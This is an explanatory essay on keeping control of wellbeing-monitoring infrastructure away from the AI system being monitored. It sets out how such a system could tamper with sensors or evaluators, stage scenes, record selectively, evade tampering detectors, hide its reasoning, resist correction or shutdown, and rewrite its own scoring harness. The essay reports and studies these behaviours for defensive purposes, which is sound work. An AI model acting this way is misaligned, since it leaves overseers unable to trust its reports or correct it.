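# Separating control of monitoring infrastructure from the AI system being monitored

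## What a wellbeing monitor observes and who controls each part of it

A wellbeing monitor is a set of cameras, sensors, surveys and software used to observe people's lives and assess how well they are living. Who controls the monitor matters when an AI system shapes those lives and its owners reward, keep or trust it according to the assessment. If the AI system also builds, runs or repairs the monitor, it can make the assessment more favorable without improving anyone's life. The usual proposal is to give control of the monitoring infrastructure to people or machines that the AI system does not direct. Accountants call the underlying principle separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no single party can both commit and conceal a falsification.

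Instruments can lose their independence from what they measure even when no AI system touches them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that benchmarks for AI models are part of the same industry as the models and are subject to the same competitive pressures. An AI system that repairs the cameras monitoring its own work is a more direct case of lost independence, and is easier to examine part by part.

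In a hypothetical example, the monitored system is an AI that runs care, food, housing and medicine for 1,000 households. It schedules nurses, orders groceries, arranges boiler repairs and dispenses pills. A wellbeing evaluator scores each household from 0 to 100. An evaluator could be a person or a written rule, but this one is a machine-learning model that its developers trained on human ratings of how people were living. Its inputs come from cameras, wearable devices and a monthly survey. A municipality pays for the service, reads the average score each month and decides whether to keep the system.

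### The monitoring chain

Everything between a life and the verdict on it makes up the monitoring chain. It has six links.

| Link | What goes in | What comes out | What someone who controls it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Everything that happens to a household | The part that happens within reach of an instrument | What people eat, which rooms they use, who visits and when |
| Sensor | Light, sound, pulse, movement, a resident's opinion | Images, readings, survey answers | Where a device points, its calibration, the wording of a question |
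| Transmission | Readings from the home | Readings at a central computer | Which readings arrive, and under which household's name |
| Storage | Readings that arrived | A history that others can consult | What stays on file, for how long, in which version |
| Evaluator | Stored readings | A score from 0 to 100 for each household | The training examples, the learned parameters |
| Report | 1,000 scores | A monthly average and a list of households in trouble | Which households count, which figures the reader sees |

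Suppose the kitchen of household 212 is empty for three days in March. The municipality learns of it only if a camera covers the kitchen, the images arrive and stay on file, the evaluator treats an empty kitchen as bad, and the report shows household 212 separately. In an average over 1,000 households, a fall from 80 to 20 in one household changes the result by only 0.06 points. Later steps cannot recover information lost at an earlier one, so even perfect storage does not help if the camera never took the picture.

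The monitored system controls the scene simply by doing its job. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which studies how an agent that learns from feedback can corrupt that feedback, treats this kind of overlap as a distinct risk. When the feedback mechanism consists of things the agent must handle anyway, accidental tampering may be very hard to avoid. The paper contrasts this with robots whose work area is physically isolated from the machines that calculate their rewards. The municipality could isolate the storage and the evaluator in the same way, but not the kitchen, because the monitored system has to stock it.

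Surveys bring the two even closer together, because the resident is both the person whose wellbeing is being measured and the measuring instrument. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. If it makes the user dependent on addictive games, the user becomes easier to please and the ratings go up, even though each rating may be sincere. Identifying this as a failure requires a standard other than the ratings. Kumar and colleagues use the idealised preferences that the user would have had before any manipulation. This defines the failure, but a survey can't measure those preferences.

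*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that outsiders can easily test the evaluator. It is a program that takes a string of bits as its input, so anyone with a copy can run it on as many test cases as they like. The relation between a household and its sensor readings takes a state of the world as its input, so nobody can query it at will. Testing the kitchen camera, for example, means putting something in the kitchen.

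### Tampering, staging and selective recording

Measurement tampering means changing measurements to show a good outcome that has not occurred. In household 212, a woman with a heart condition has spent two days in bed without her medicine. Her wearable device detected her inactivity, but the stored record shows two days of ordinary walking, and the household's score stays at 84.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) is concerned with cases where a system subverts several measurements together. It calls an example a real positive if every measurement is good and the outcome is good too, and a fake positive if every measurement is good but the outcome is not. If the woman's wearable record shows walking while the bedroom camera shows her in bed, an auditor can investigate the disagreement, but a fake positive contains no such disagreement.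 In the untrusted part of one of the paper's training sets, 10% of the examples are fake positives and 40% are real positives, so one in five of the examples with all-good measurements has a bad outcome. The researchers chose that proportion, and it is not an estimate of how often tampering would happen in practice.

Much of the literature uses a separate term for changes to the evaluator. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses "measurement tampering" for interference with sensors or data collection, which it expects especially from systems that act on the physical world. It uses "reward tampering" for changes to the reward function or its calculation, which it links more to systems such as coding assistants. The household system could in principle do either. The municipality sees only a score, and an altered reading and an altered evaluator can both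 produce the same false 84, so it makes sense to call both measurement tampering and specify which part was altered.

Staging means arranging what happens in front of an intact sensor or an honest inspector so that it misleads. For example, the kitchen camera in household 212 might cover only one shelf, which is always full while the other cupboards are bare. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI-run vault where a reassuring picture of a diamond may come from an altered camera or, if the scene is staged, from a fake diamond. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over, so the exhaust readings were accurate but misleading (Issues in Science and Technology).

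Some researchers define tampering more broadly. Everitt and colleagues discuss an agent that puts a picture in front of its camera. In one sense the camera is unchanged, since it still shows whatever is in front of it, but they class the act as tampering with the input because the image no longer tracks the features that matter for the task. Roger and colleagues likewise count a decoy rock, as hard as a diamond, as tampering with a hardness measurement. These broader definitions are reasonable for deciding whether the agent has cheated. The narrower terms are better for protecting a monitor, because verifying that nobody has altered a camera doesn't prevent the agent from staging what it films.

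Selective recording means choosing when, where or whom to record so that the records give a false picture, even though each one is true and no scene was arranged. Suppose 900 of the households are doing well and would score 85, while 100 are doing badly and would score 30. The average over all of them is 79.5. If the instruments aren't recording in 80 of the 100 bad households, the average over the remaining 920 is 83.8, and an auditor who checks every record will find nothing wrong with any of them.

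All of this differs from an evaluator that misjudges honest inputs. Suppose the human raters whose judgements trained the evaluator tended to assume that quiet homes were contented. A household in which everyone is sedated all day would then score well. The records are accurate and complete, and the residents really are quiet whether or not a camera is running. If the system sedates people because quiet scores well, it is gaming a bad standard, but every part of the chain has passed on accurate information. It is staging if the system instead leaves them sedated all day and has them up and dressed only for the hour when the camera runs.

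The cases can be distinguished using notation close to that of Everitt and colleagues. Let $s$ be the true state of a household, $o = O(s;\theta_O)$ the readings that reach the evaluator, and $v = E(o;\theta_E)$ the score. Here $\theta_O$ is the condition of the sensors, lines and storage, and $\theta_E$ is the evaluator's learned parameters. Tampering changes $\theta_O$ or $\theta_E$, or overwrites $o$ or $v$ directly. Staging changes only the parts of $s$ that $O$ picks up, without any tampering. Selective recording determines which households and hours pass through $O$. Misjudgement is a fault that the developers left in $E$, so sealing every camera in the 1,000 homes would not correct it.

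### Building, operating and maintaining the chain

"Control of the monitor" can mean several things, and a municipality that has secured one of them may have given away the others.

Whoever builds the chain decides where the cameras go, what the survey asks, and which ratings train the evaluator, and these choices determine what the chain can register. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI system that manages an economy and earns its reward from indicators such as the unemployment rate. The system finds ways to influence survey techniques so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment does not. Design choices like these continue to affect what is measured after the builder has left. An inspector who compares the finished monitor with its specification will miss the flaw, because the specification contains it too.

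The operator of the chain makes the daily choices, such as which households get the survey this week, which hours the cameras cover and which alarms go to a human. These choices mostly control coverage, so they allow the operator to record selectively. A new operator can restore full coverage on the first day but cannot recover the months that nobody recorded.

Maintenance is easy to overlook. A maintainer has a legitimate reason to open the devices, replace their software and reset their calibration, and from outside a repair looks much like an alteration. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out that it can write its own update, replacing its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. How long the damage lasts depends on what the maintainer changes. In the simulated world of Kumar and colleagues,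 the distance between two physical blocks stores the reward. If the agent shifts the offset block, the reading is wrong until the next value comes in. If it shifts the base block, every later reading is wrong as well. Resetting the zero point of a household's medical sensor would likewise affect every later reading.

A maintainer can also cause harm by failing to act. Kumar and colleagues concede that they have no principled way to tell an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to preserve the conditions its feedback needs, but they can measure how much corruption occurs and compare it with that of a baseline agent. The municipality faces the same difficulty with its 80 silent households. It would want to know how often cameras fail in households that are doing well, or in those that another contractor maintains. Without such a comparison, it knows only that 80 sets of instruments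 stopped working.

One argument against giving the monitor its own sensors is that shared sensors modestly discourage falsification. If the system needs the same cameras to run the households that the evaluator uses to score them, falsifying the pictures deprives it of information it needs for its work. Everitt and colleagues note that this deterrent disappears when the agent and the reward function have different observations. The monitor's own sensors should therefore be harder for the system to reach than the shared ones.

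### Who reads the verdict

So far, the people reading the monitor have worked for a municipality, outside the system, and could act on what they saw. They can send a nurse to household 212, retrain the evaluator, or replace the system. They need to be able to both read the monitor and act on it, because seeing the score fall doesn't help if they can't respond.

In the other setting, the system itself uses the evaluator to judge which plans are good, and nobody outside can correct it. Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal, which Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*, also has the system use the evaluator this way. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, and designers would then hard-wire the result as the values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine, given enough power, would fill the galaxy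 with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In his *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard answered that even simple neural networks can learn to tell tiny smiley faces from human ones. He is right about that example, because a designer can add it to the training data. The harder cases are the ones nobody thought of. When the evaluator gets one of those wrong, an outside reader can still correct it in the first setting, but not in this one.

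One setting can turn into the other without anyone deciding it should. Kumar and colleagues describe an AI system managing a company whose owners come to rely on automated tools to understand what is going on. At some point the system takes control of the tools. Reported results stay excellent, but the owners' shutdown commands have no effect. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues considered this scenario far removed from the machine learning of the day, but included it because the consequences would be so severe.

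The setting without an outside reader matters most for scenarios in which a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, has taken control but keeps people alive because its goals depend partly on a flawed evaluator of human wellbeing. How those people live depends heavily on exactly what input the AI gives the evaluator.

The monitored AI system may care only about the score the monitor produces. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes an idealised agent that receives a large reward as a sign that the world is satisfactory. The agent may conclude that what was satisfactory was the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this. To such a system, a stored score of 100 is as good as 1,000 thriving households, so the score gives it no reason to keep the households.

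It may instead apply the evaluator to predicted sensor readings, as in the set-up Christiano and colleagues examine, where a search picks the plans whose predicted camera footage looks good. People then affect a plan's score only as far as they appear on camera, so the plan with the full shelf and bare cupboards behind it scores well.

The system may instead apply the evaluator to its own beliefs about how the households are doing, a design that Everitt and colleagues trace to a later proposal of Hibbard's. Fooling the cameras would then gain nothing, because the system would know that it had fooled them. Everitt and colleagues add that the evaluator must interpret those beliefs accurately. If it does, the households really do live in whatever way the evaluator scores highly. With the evaluator that scored quiet as contentment, all 1,000 households would be sedated, and the system would have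 an accurate record of this.

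## Why control of the monitor can make its reports uninformative

The municipality can send a nurse or replace the household system, but this helps only if it can tell from the monitor's reports which households are in trouble. A system that controls the monitor and is rewarded for good reports has a reason to forge them whenever that is easier than helping the household. If it does, the reports will be good however people live, so they will carry no information about which households are in trouble.

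### What a good report is worth

A good report is evidence that a household lives well only if such a report is likelier when the household lives well than when it does not. Suppose the municipality starts with a belief of 0.9 that any given household is living well. An honest monitor reports "well" for 95% of the households that are living well and, by mistake, for 5% of those that are not. Writing $G$ for a household that lives well and $W$ for a report of "well", Bayes' rule gives

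$$P(G \mid W) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.95}{0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.855}{0.860} \approx 0.994.$$

Now suppose the system forges the report in 90% of the bad cases. The other 10% still go through the honest monitor, so a household that lives badly gets a report of "well" with probability $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.905$. The same report now gives

$$P(G \mid W) = \frac{0.855}{0.855 + 0.1 \times 0.905} = \frac{0.855}{0.9455} \approx 0.904.$$

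The municipality now learns almost nothing from a report of "well". That report was 19 times as likely for a good household as for a bad one under the honest monitor, but is only 1.05 times as likely under the forged one. If the system forged about 95% of the bad cases, the report would be equally likely for both kinds of household and therefore uninformative. If it forged more than that, a report of "well" would be slight evidence that the household is bad, because good households would still have false alarms and bad ones would have hardly any alarms.

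Reports of trouble lose their value too. Of 1,000 households, 900 are living well and 100 badly. Before the forging, the monitor flags 140 households, 95 of which are in trouble. After the forging, it flags about 55, of which 45 are false alarms. A nurse who visits every flagged household finds trouble in fewer than one in five, and may well conclude that the monitor is too sensitive, even though about 90 households in trouble get no visit.

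These figures apply to a municipality that knows about the forging. One that doesn't know will still put the probability at 0.994, so it will expect about one in 170 of the households reported as "well" to be living badly, when the true proportion is nearly one in ten.

More sensors do not necessarily help. Two "well" reports from honest devices with independent errors would raise the belief to 0.9997. If the system can forge both reports at once in 90% of the bad cases, they leave the belief at 0.9002, slightly lower than with one device it can forge. The municipality needs a second device that the system cannot forge.

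### When forging is cheaper than helping

The 90% in this example is an assumption. Whether a system would forge anything depends on what it gains and loses by doing so. Let $c_R$ be the cost to the system of improving a household's life enough to earn a good report, $c_F$ the cost of falsifying the report, $p$ the chance that someone finds out, and $L$ the penalty if they do. If the reward for a good report is the same either way, and the system counts nothing else, it prefers to falsify when

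$$c_F + pL < c_R.$$

Suppose proper care for household 212 would use 400 units of a resource the system could use elsewhere, such as money or nursing hours. If an outside contractor runs the monitor, forging a report might use 50 units, with a 10% chance of detection and a penalty of 5,000. The expected loss from forging is then 550, which is more than 400, so the system sends the nurse. If the system runs the monitor itself, forging might use only 5 units, with a 2% chance of detection. The expected loss falls to 105, so the system forges the report.

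Both numbers fall because an operator doesn't need to break in and also receives the evidence that could expose it. It already has the passwords and a legitimate reason to open the devices. If a wearable's record disagrees with a camera's, the operator gets the alert and can log the disagreement as a device fault, then "repair" the device.

The municipality could raise the penalty, but with a 2% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 19,750 to make honesty cheaper. Keeping the old penalty and raising the chance of detection to 8% would also make honesty cheaper. No penalty works if the chance of detection is zero, and an operator that controls every record may bring that chance close to zero.

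The comparison also appears in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical AI safety research. If a system picks plans by their predicted sensor readings, and tampering is easier than achieving the goal, it will tend to find plans that tamper. People can make the sensors harder to corrupt each time they find a weakness, but ARC warns that this may produce systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically. In terms of the inequality, the system behaves well while forging is harder than helping, and its good record doesn't help predict when that will change.

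Greater skill makes it easier for the system to help people as well as to forge reports, so forging need not always become the easier option. A better system might diagnose the woman with the heart condition sooner and with less effort. But some problems stay hard to fix however skilled the system is. It can't bring back a widow's husband, but it can alter her survey answer as easily as anyone else's. The incentive to forge will therefore be strongest in the households the system can help least.

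One response is to strengthen the sensors until tampering with them is harder than doing the task. ARC suggests using many redundant sensors, deliberately trying to defeat them, and having other AI systems help find their weak points. Reviewers could reject any plan whose record looked as if it might involve tampering, without having to prove that it did. But ARC notes that a "sensor reading" may ultimately be whatever is stored in a dataset in some data centre, so a system that seized the data centre could erase every trace of tampering. ARC also finds it frightening to depend on a world where the most capable systems would tamper if they could, and only the balance of physical power prevents them.

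### The delusion box

Researchers have studied formally which kinds of agent would falsify their own inputs if they could. Ring and Orseau (2011) gave an early answer in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They split the environment into an inner environment, which produces observations, and a "delusion box", which the observations pass through before reaching the agent. At each step $t$, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program $d_t$ for the box to run. It then observes $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$, where $o^e_t$ is the inner environment's original observation. The box initially passes observations through unchanged. An agent that controls its own monitor is in a similar position.

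Ring and Orseau compare four idealised agents that differ in what they maximise:

- A reinforcement learner, which maximises a reward contained in its observations, programs the box to show the maximum reward at every step.
- A goal-seeker, which succeeds when its observations match a goal, has the box show it the shortest sequence that counts as success.
- A prediction-seeker, which scores by predicting its next observation, has the box show it something perfectly predictable.
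- A knowledge-seeker, which tries to learn as much as it can about its environment, avoids constant use of the box, because a display that it programmed itself teaches it nothing.

For the reinforcement learner they derive a threshold. Let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects if the box exists and it does not use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$, since the reward is 1 whenever the box is real. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar{r} + (1-P)$, even if the agent would get the full reward in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once

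$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}.$$

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, while one that expects 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure. Expecting more from honest work can delay the switch, but an agent that is certain the box exists will always use it unless honest work already earns the maximum.

Only the knowledge-seeker behaves as its designers intended, and it would be a poor manager for 1,000 households because it has no interest in their welfare. The reinforcement learner is also more dangerous than someone lost in a daydream, because it has to falsify only its reward and can still see everything else. Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, a reinforcement learner with a delusion box has the same best policy as an agent whose only task is to survive, because it receives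 the maximum reward for as long as nobody changes it. A household system of this kind would have a strong reason to resist replacement.

The agents are idealised, and no computer could run the theoretical model they are based on. Ring and Orseau did not rigorously prove most of their results, so they call them "statements" supported by "arguments". They also designed the reinforcement learner to pursue the reward signal, while the municipality would hope its own system had learned to care about the households.

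Cohen and colleagues argue that a system might still come to care about the signal if it suspects that its reward depends on high scores rather than on people's lives going well. It can tell these two hypotheses apart only by raising the score without helping anyone. When it does this and still gets the reward, only the hypothesis about scores fits the result.

The argument depends on several assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about how its environment works, or it may never consider the idea about scores. It must plan over a long period in an environment it does not fully know, and act sensibly on the value of learning more. It must not begin with a strong bias towards the intended hypothesis, and the experiment must require little sacrifice. The worst outcomes also require the agent to be able to seize control of its reward and outmanoeuvre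 the people who try to stop it. According to the University of Oxford, the paper concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food.

The assumption about bias is easy to dispute, because nobody knows which hypotheses training will favour. Whether the system would lose much by trying the experiment, the subject of the other assumption, depends partly on who runs the monitor, because a system that can edit its own readings loses almost nothing by trying it.

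A more basic objection is that training by reward does not guarantee a system that seeks reward. A person can likewise predict that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it. This is a good reason to doubt that every trained system will behave like Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner. The objection matters less for the municipality, because it keeps or dismisses the system according to the score. A system with almost any long-term aim would have a reason to stay in place, and therefore to keep the score high.

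### Tampering with the evaluator and with its inputs

A causal influence diagram shows more precisely where the incentive comes from. Its nodes are an agent's decisions, facts about the world and the agent's rewards, and its arrows show causal influence. Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to find instrumental goals, which are things an agent has reason to bring about because they lead to reward. Influencing a fact can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards.

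In the diagram for household 212, three paths lead from the square for this month's nursing and deliveries to the diamond for the score. The intended path goes through the circle for how the residents live and then the circle for the sensor readings. The second goes through the condition of the sensors and then the readings. Using it is tampering with the inputs of the reward function, which here is the wellbeing evaluator. The third goes through only the evaluator's learned parameters, and using it is tampering with the reward function itself.

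The diagram can prove only that an incentive is absent. Without a path, the system has nothing to gain, but a path doesn't prove that an incentive exists, because an arrow only means that one thing may influence another. Separating control of the monitor is an attempt to remove the arrows from the system's decisions to the sensors and the evaluator. Everitt and colleagues don't expect this kind of protection to hold indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. They leave those arrows in place and change what the agent optimises, so that the paths no longer lead to anything it is trying to increase.

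### Designing the incentive away

For tampering with the reward function, their main proposal goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who was designing agents able to rewrite their own code. The redesigned agent judges its plans by its current reward function. An ordinary agent at time $k$ maximises $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world at a later time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function installed by then. The redesigned agent maximises $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k)$. In April, the household system would apply April's evaluator to its prediction of May. A plan to rewrite the evaluator in May would gain nothing, because April's evaluator would still detect the sick woman in bed.

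An agent that evaluates plans with its current reward function can become too protective of that function. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which the agent should gather diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Meeting the user would correct the mistake. An ordinary agent changes its settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, and gathers both. An agent that evaluates plans with its current function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. A third agent plans as if its current function would guide all its later actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

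The guarantee for this last variant requires that the reward depend on the state of the world and not on the reward function's own settings. It also requires that the reward function be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. As an example of how privacy can fail, Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might alter its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate.

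If the municipality reads the same evaluator that guides the system, a wellbeing monitor fails the privacy condition almost by definition. The municipality uses the scores to set next year's budget and decide whether to keep the system. A system that judges its plans by April's evaluator could still gain by altering May's, because a better score in May would bring in money for the plans that April's evaluator rates highly. Giving the system a private copy of the evaluator would remove this incentive to alter the copy, but the municipality's version would still need protection.

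Tampering with the inputs is harder to eliminate, because a designer can save a copy of today's evaluator but can't preserve the relation between what happens in a household and what its sensors record. If a frozen evaluator scores predicted camera footage, it will still give full marks when that predicted footage is forged.

In principle, a reward function can ignore effects that come only through the sensor by scoring the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed course of action reliably does the task, the function can reward only that course and give nothing for anything else, including tampering. But someone who could write down the right course of action for 1,000 households could install it directly, and would hardly need a system that learns from rewards.

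Another is Hibbard's design, in which the evaluator scores the system's own beliefs, so forging readings brings no reward. The evaluator must keep interpreting those beliefs correctly as the system's model of the world changes, and Everitt and colleagues give a simple example of how this can fail. One version of a model might store 90% confidence in the first of two possible states as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An evaluator built for the earlier version would then reward the opposite behaviour, even though the world had not changed.

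The beliefs must also be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard argues that an agent with an inaccurate model would suffer much simpler failures long before it began to deceive itself. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. His argument is convincing for errors that soon hurt the agent, but a household system can be badly wrong about loneliness without any such accident. Everitt and colleagues note that training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent progress on the task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. If no camera, wearable or survey registers loneliness, the system may predict every reading perfectly without having any belief about loneliness for the evaluator to score.

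### Decoupled approval

Another proposal, which researchers have tested on trained agents, changes how the agent learns. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives feedback on the action it has just taken. If that action corrupts the feedback, the corrupted feedback reinforces the action.

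Their agent learns from approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action would be in the present situation, including its long-term effects. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, which gives the probability of each action. It takes one, $a$, and asks the supervisor to rate the other, $k$. The effects of $a$ may corrupt the rating before the agent receives it. The agent then makes $k$ more or less likely according to the rating it receives, and learns nothing directly about $a$.

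Suppose the system can either help a household, which deserves a rating of 1, or shift the zero point of the feedback device, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. An ordinary agent receives 1 after helping and 10 after tampering, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent currently picks each option half the time, it tampers in half of the steps where helping is rated and half of those where tampering is rated, so tampering adds 5 on average to both ratings. Helping then receives an average of 6 and tampering an average of 5, so the agent learns to help.

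The general proof works in the same way. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the honest approval of action $k$ in situation $s$, $c$ the corruption, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with parameters $\theta$. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

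The corruption separates into its own product because its cause, $a$, is independent of $k$. The last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all the actions sum to one, so on average the agent learns exactly what it would have learned from uncorrupted feedback.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in REALab, a simulated world where physical blocks store the feedback and the agent can move them. The agent's task was to collect apples, including a large one behind a locked door. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They tried approval with two standard learning methods, policy gradients and Q-learning.

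| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average return on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

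The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is a fair estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled policy gradients reduced the rate to that level.

Most of the fall from 78% came from approval alone. An approval agent takes the action rated best now and does not plan ahead to create chances to tamper. In the experiments, it still tampered when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples. Uesato and colleagues caution that the benefit of approval depends on the task, though they say it may be enough when every chance to tamper is far from the agent's normal path. A household system works among the sensors, in kitchens and bedrooms, so it would depend more on the decoupling.

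The detector caught every episode with tampering when the researchers tested it on an agent that had not trained against it. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for being caught, and it eventually learned a way of tampering that the detector did not recognise, escaping detection in 46% of episodes. A high chance of detection today is therefore a poor guide to the chance after the system has had time to adapt.

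The guarantee for decoupled approval depends on the corruption adding the same amount to a rating whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails if taking an action raises the ratings of that action more than the ratings of others. For example, a household system might persuade its supervisor that moving cameras out of bedrooms protects people's dignity. Each time it moved a camera for this reason, the supervisor would become more likely to approve of moving cameras.

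The supervisor must also give accurate approval. In the experiment, this came from a neural network that the researchers had trained on the true rewards. A municipal supervisor has no access to true rewards, and she would have to judge actions that the system never took, in homes she may know only through the monitor. If the stored record shows the sick woman walking about, the supervisor will honestly disapprove of sending a nurse. Decoupling removes the reward for corrupting her answers, but it doesn't give her the facts about the household that are missing from the monitor's record. She needs a source of information that the system does not control, which the separate monitor was meant to provide.

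Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, doubts technical cures in general. He argues that when people impose an end on a capable system over a long period, certain means become necessary to that end, so the tendency to pursue them is something to manage rather than a defect to remove. His argument is philosophical, and he tests none of the designs above. The REALab result counts against the strongest form of the argument, since a change to the learning rule removed nearly all the tampering that was not accidental. But that agent was collecting apples for a supervisor who already knew the right answers, and the municipality cannot assume that the same would hold for its households.

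### A system with good aims

A system that wanted people to live well would have no reason to forge anything. It might also be the best operator for its monitor, since it knows the homes and would be the first to notice a dead camera. Hiring a contractor costs money that could pay for nurses. If the municipality knew it had such a system, separating control of the monitor would be largely a waste.

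The municipality has a monitor because it does not know whether the system is honest, and it can't find out from reports that the system produces itself. Suppose it is 80% confident that the system is honest and thinks there is a 20% chance that the system forges 90% of the bad cases. A household that lives badly would then be reported as "well" with probability $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.905 = 0.221$. A good report would raise the municipality's belief that the household lives well to about 0.975 instead of 0.994, so the chance that the report is wrong rises from 0.6% to 2.5%. The possibility of forgery therefore adds more error than the sensors' honest mistakes cause on their own.

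A long record of good results does not remove the suspicion that a system is forging its reports. If 900 households were living well and 100 badly, an honest system would report about 860 as "well" and a forging system about 945. A municipality with no other way of knowing the true number would think the forging system had done better work, and would dismiss the honest one if it chose between them on their results.

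## AI systems that altered their own measurement or monitoring

So far, the reasons to expect forged reports have come from idealised agents and one experiment with apples. There is now more direct evidence, nearly all of it from software, where an AI system often has permission to edit the program that scores it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two more cases from its own engineering work.

### Early experiments

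In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues studied language models tampering with their own rewards. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that a model rewarded for simpler forms of gaming can go on to tamper with the reward itself. Because the 2024 study used a controlled training setup, it shows that this progression can occur, but not how often it would in ordinary training.

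Roger and colleagues studied how to detect measurement tampering rather than how to provoke it. They wrote the tampering into their examples by hand or had GPT-4 write it, so that they would have correct labels. Each example pairs a text with several yes-or-no measurements of some outcome, and the detector has to separate real positives from fake ones without seeing those labels.

| Dataset | What the examples describe | What the measurements cover | How the detection methods did |
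|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Short programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault | The shine, hardness and printed description of the contents | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | GPT-4's stories about an AI that must reach a profit target | What an auditor finds on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transactions | Three methods beat the baselines but stayed far from the ceiling |
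| Text properties | Texts that a GPT model rewrites according to a list of conditions | Three questions about the rewritten text | Two methods beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | Programs, some of them wrong | The results of 5 to 10 tests | The baselines did better than the new methods |

The researchers trained a language model to predict every measurement, including the falsified ones, and the detectors used its predictions. Suppose the model predicts good readings from both the wearable and the bedroom camera in household 212. It may base this prediction on the woman being well, or on something interfering with both devices. If the model's internal calculations differ between the two cases, a simple classifier called a probe may be able to detect the difference.

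One of the better methods trained the probe to distinguish examples where the measurements disagreed from a trusted set in which the researchers had ruled out tampering. Disagreement suggests that something interfered with at least one measurement. The researchers then applied the probe to examples where every measurement was positive. They scored it by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, which is 50% for random guessing. They used the score of a model trained on the correct labels as the upper limit.

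On the stories, a model given the correct answers was close to perfect, and no detector came near it. On the diamonds, Roger and colleagues write in one place that the four methods came close to the ceiling and in another that they did not. The methods failed on function correctness because the models predicted the test results poorly, and a probe cannot recover knowledge that the model lacks. To use this approach, a municipality would need a model that predicts its sensor readings well and a trusted set of households whose condition people had established without the sensors.

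Later work found that a detector can stop working once researchers train against it. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes an OpenAI study in which GPT-4o read the written reasoning of a more advanced model during training. The advanced model sometimes passed tests without doing the work, and often wrote that it planned to do so. Two such strategies affected nearly all the training environments until researchers fixed the weaknesses by hand. When the researchers penalised the model for writing down these plans, it stopped writing them but kept taking the shortcuts. The REALab agent, which had no written reasoning, had learned to escape its tampering detector in much the same way.

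### Agents that rewrite their own harness

A language model that works as an agent needs software, called a harness, to call the model, give it tools, store its memory and run its tests. A self-improving agent rewrites its harness, tries the new version on some tasks, and keeps the versions that score best. In some of these systems, the agent can also rewrite the code that calculates and records the score.

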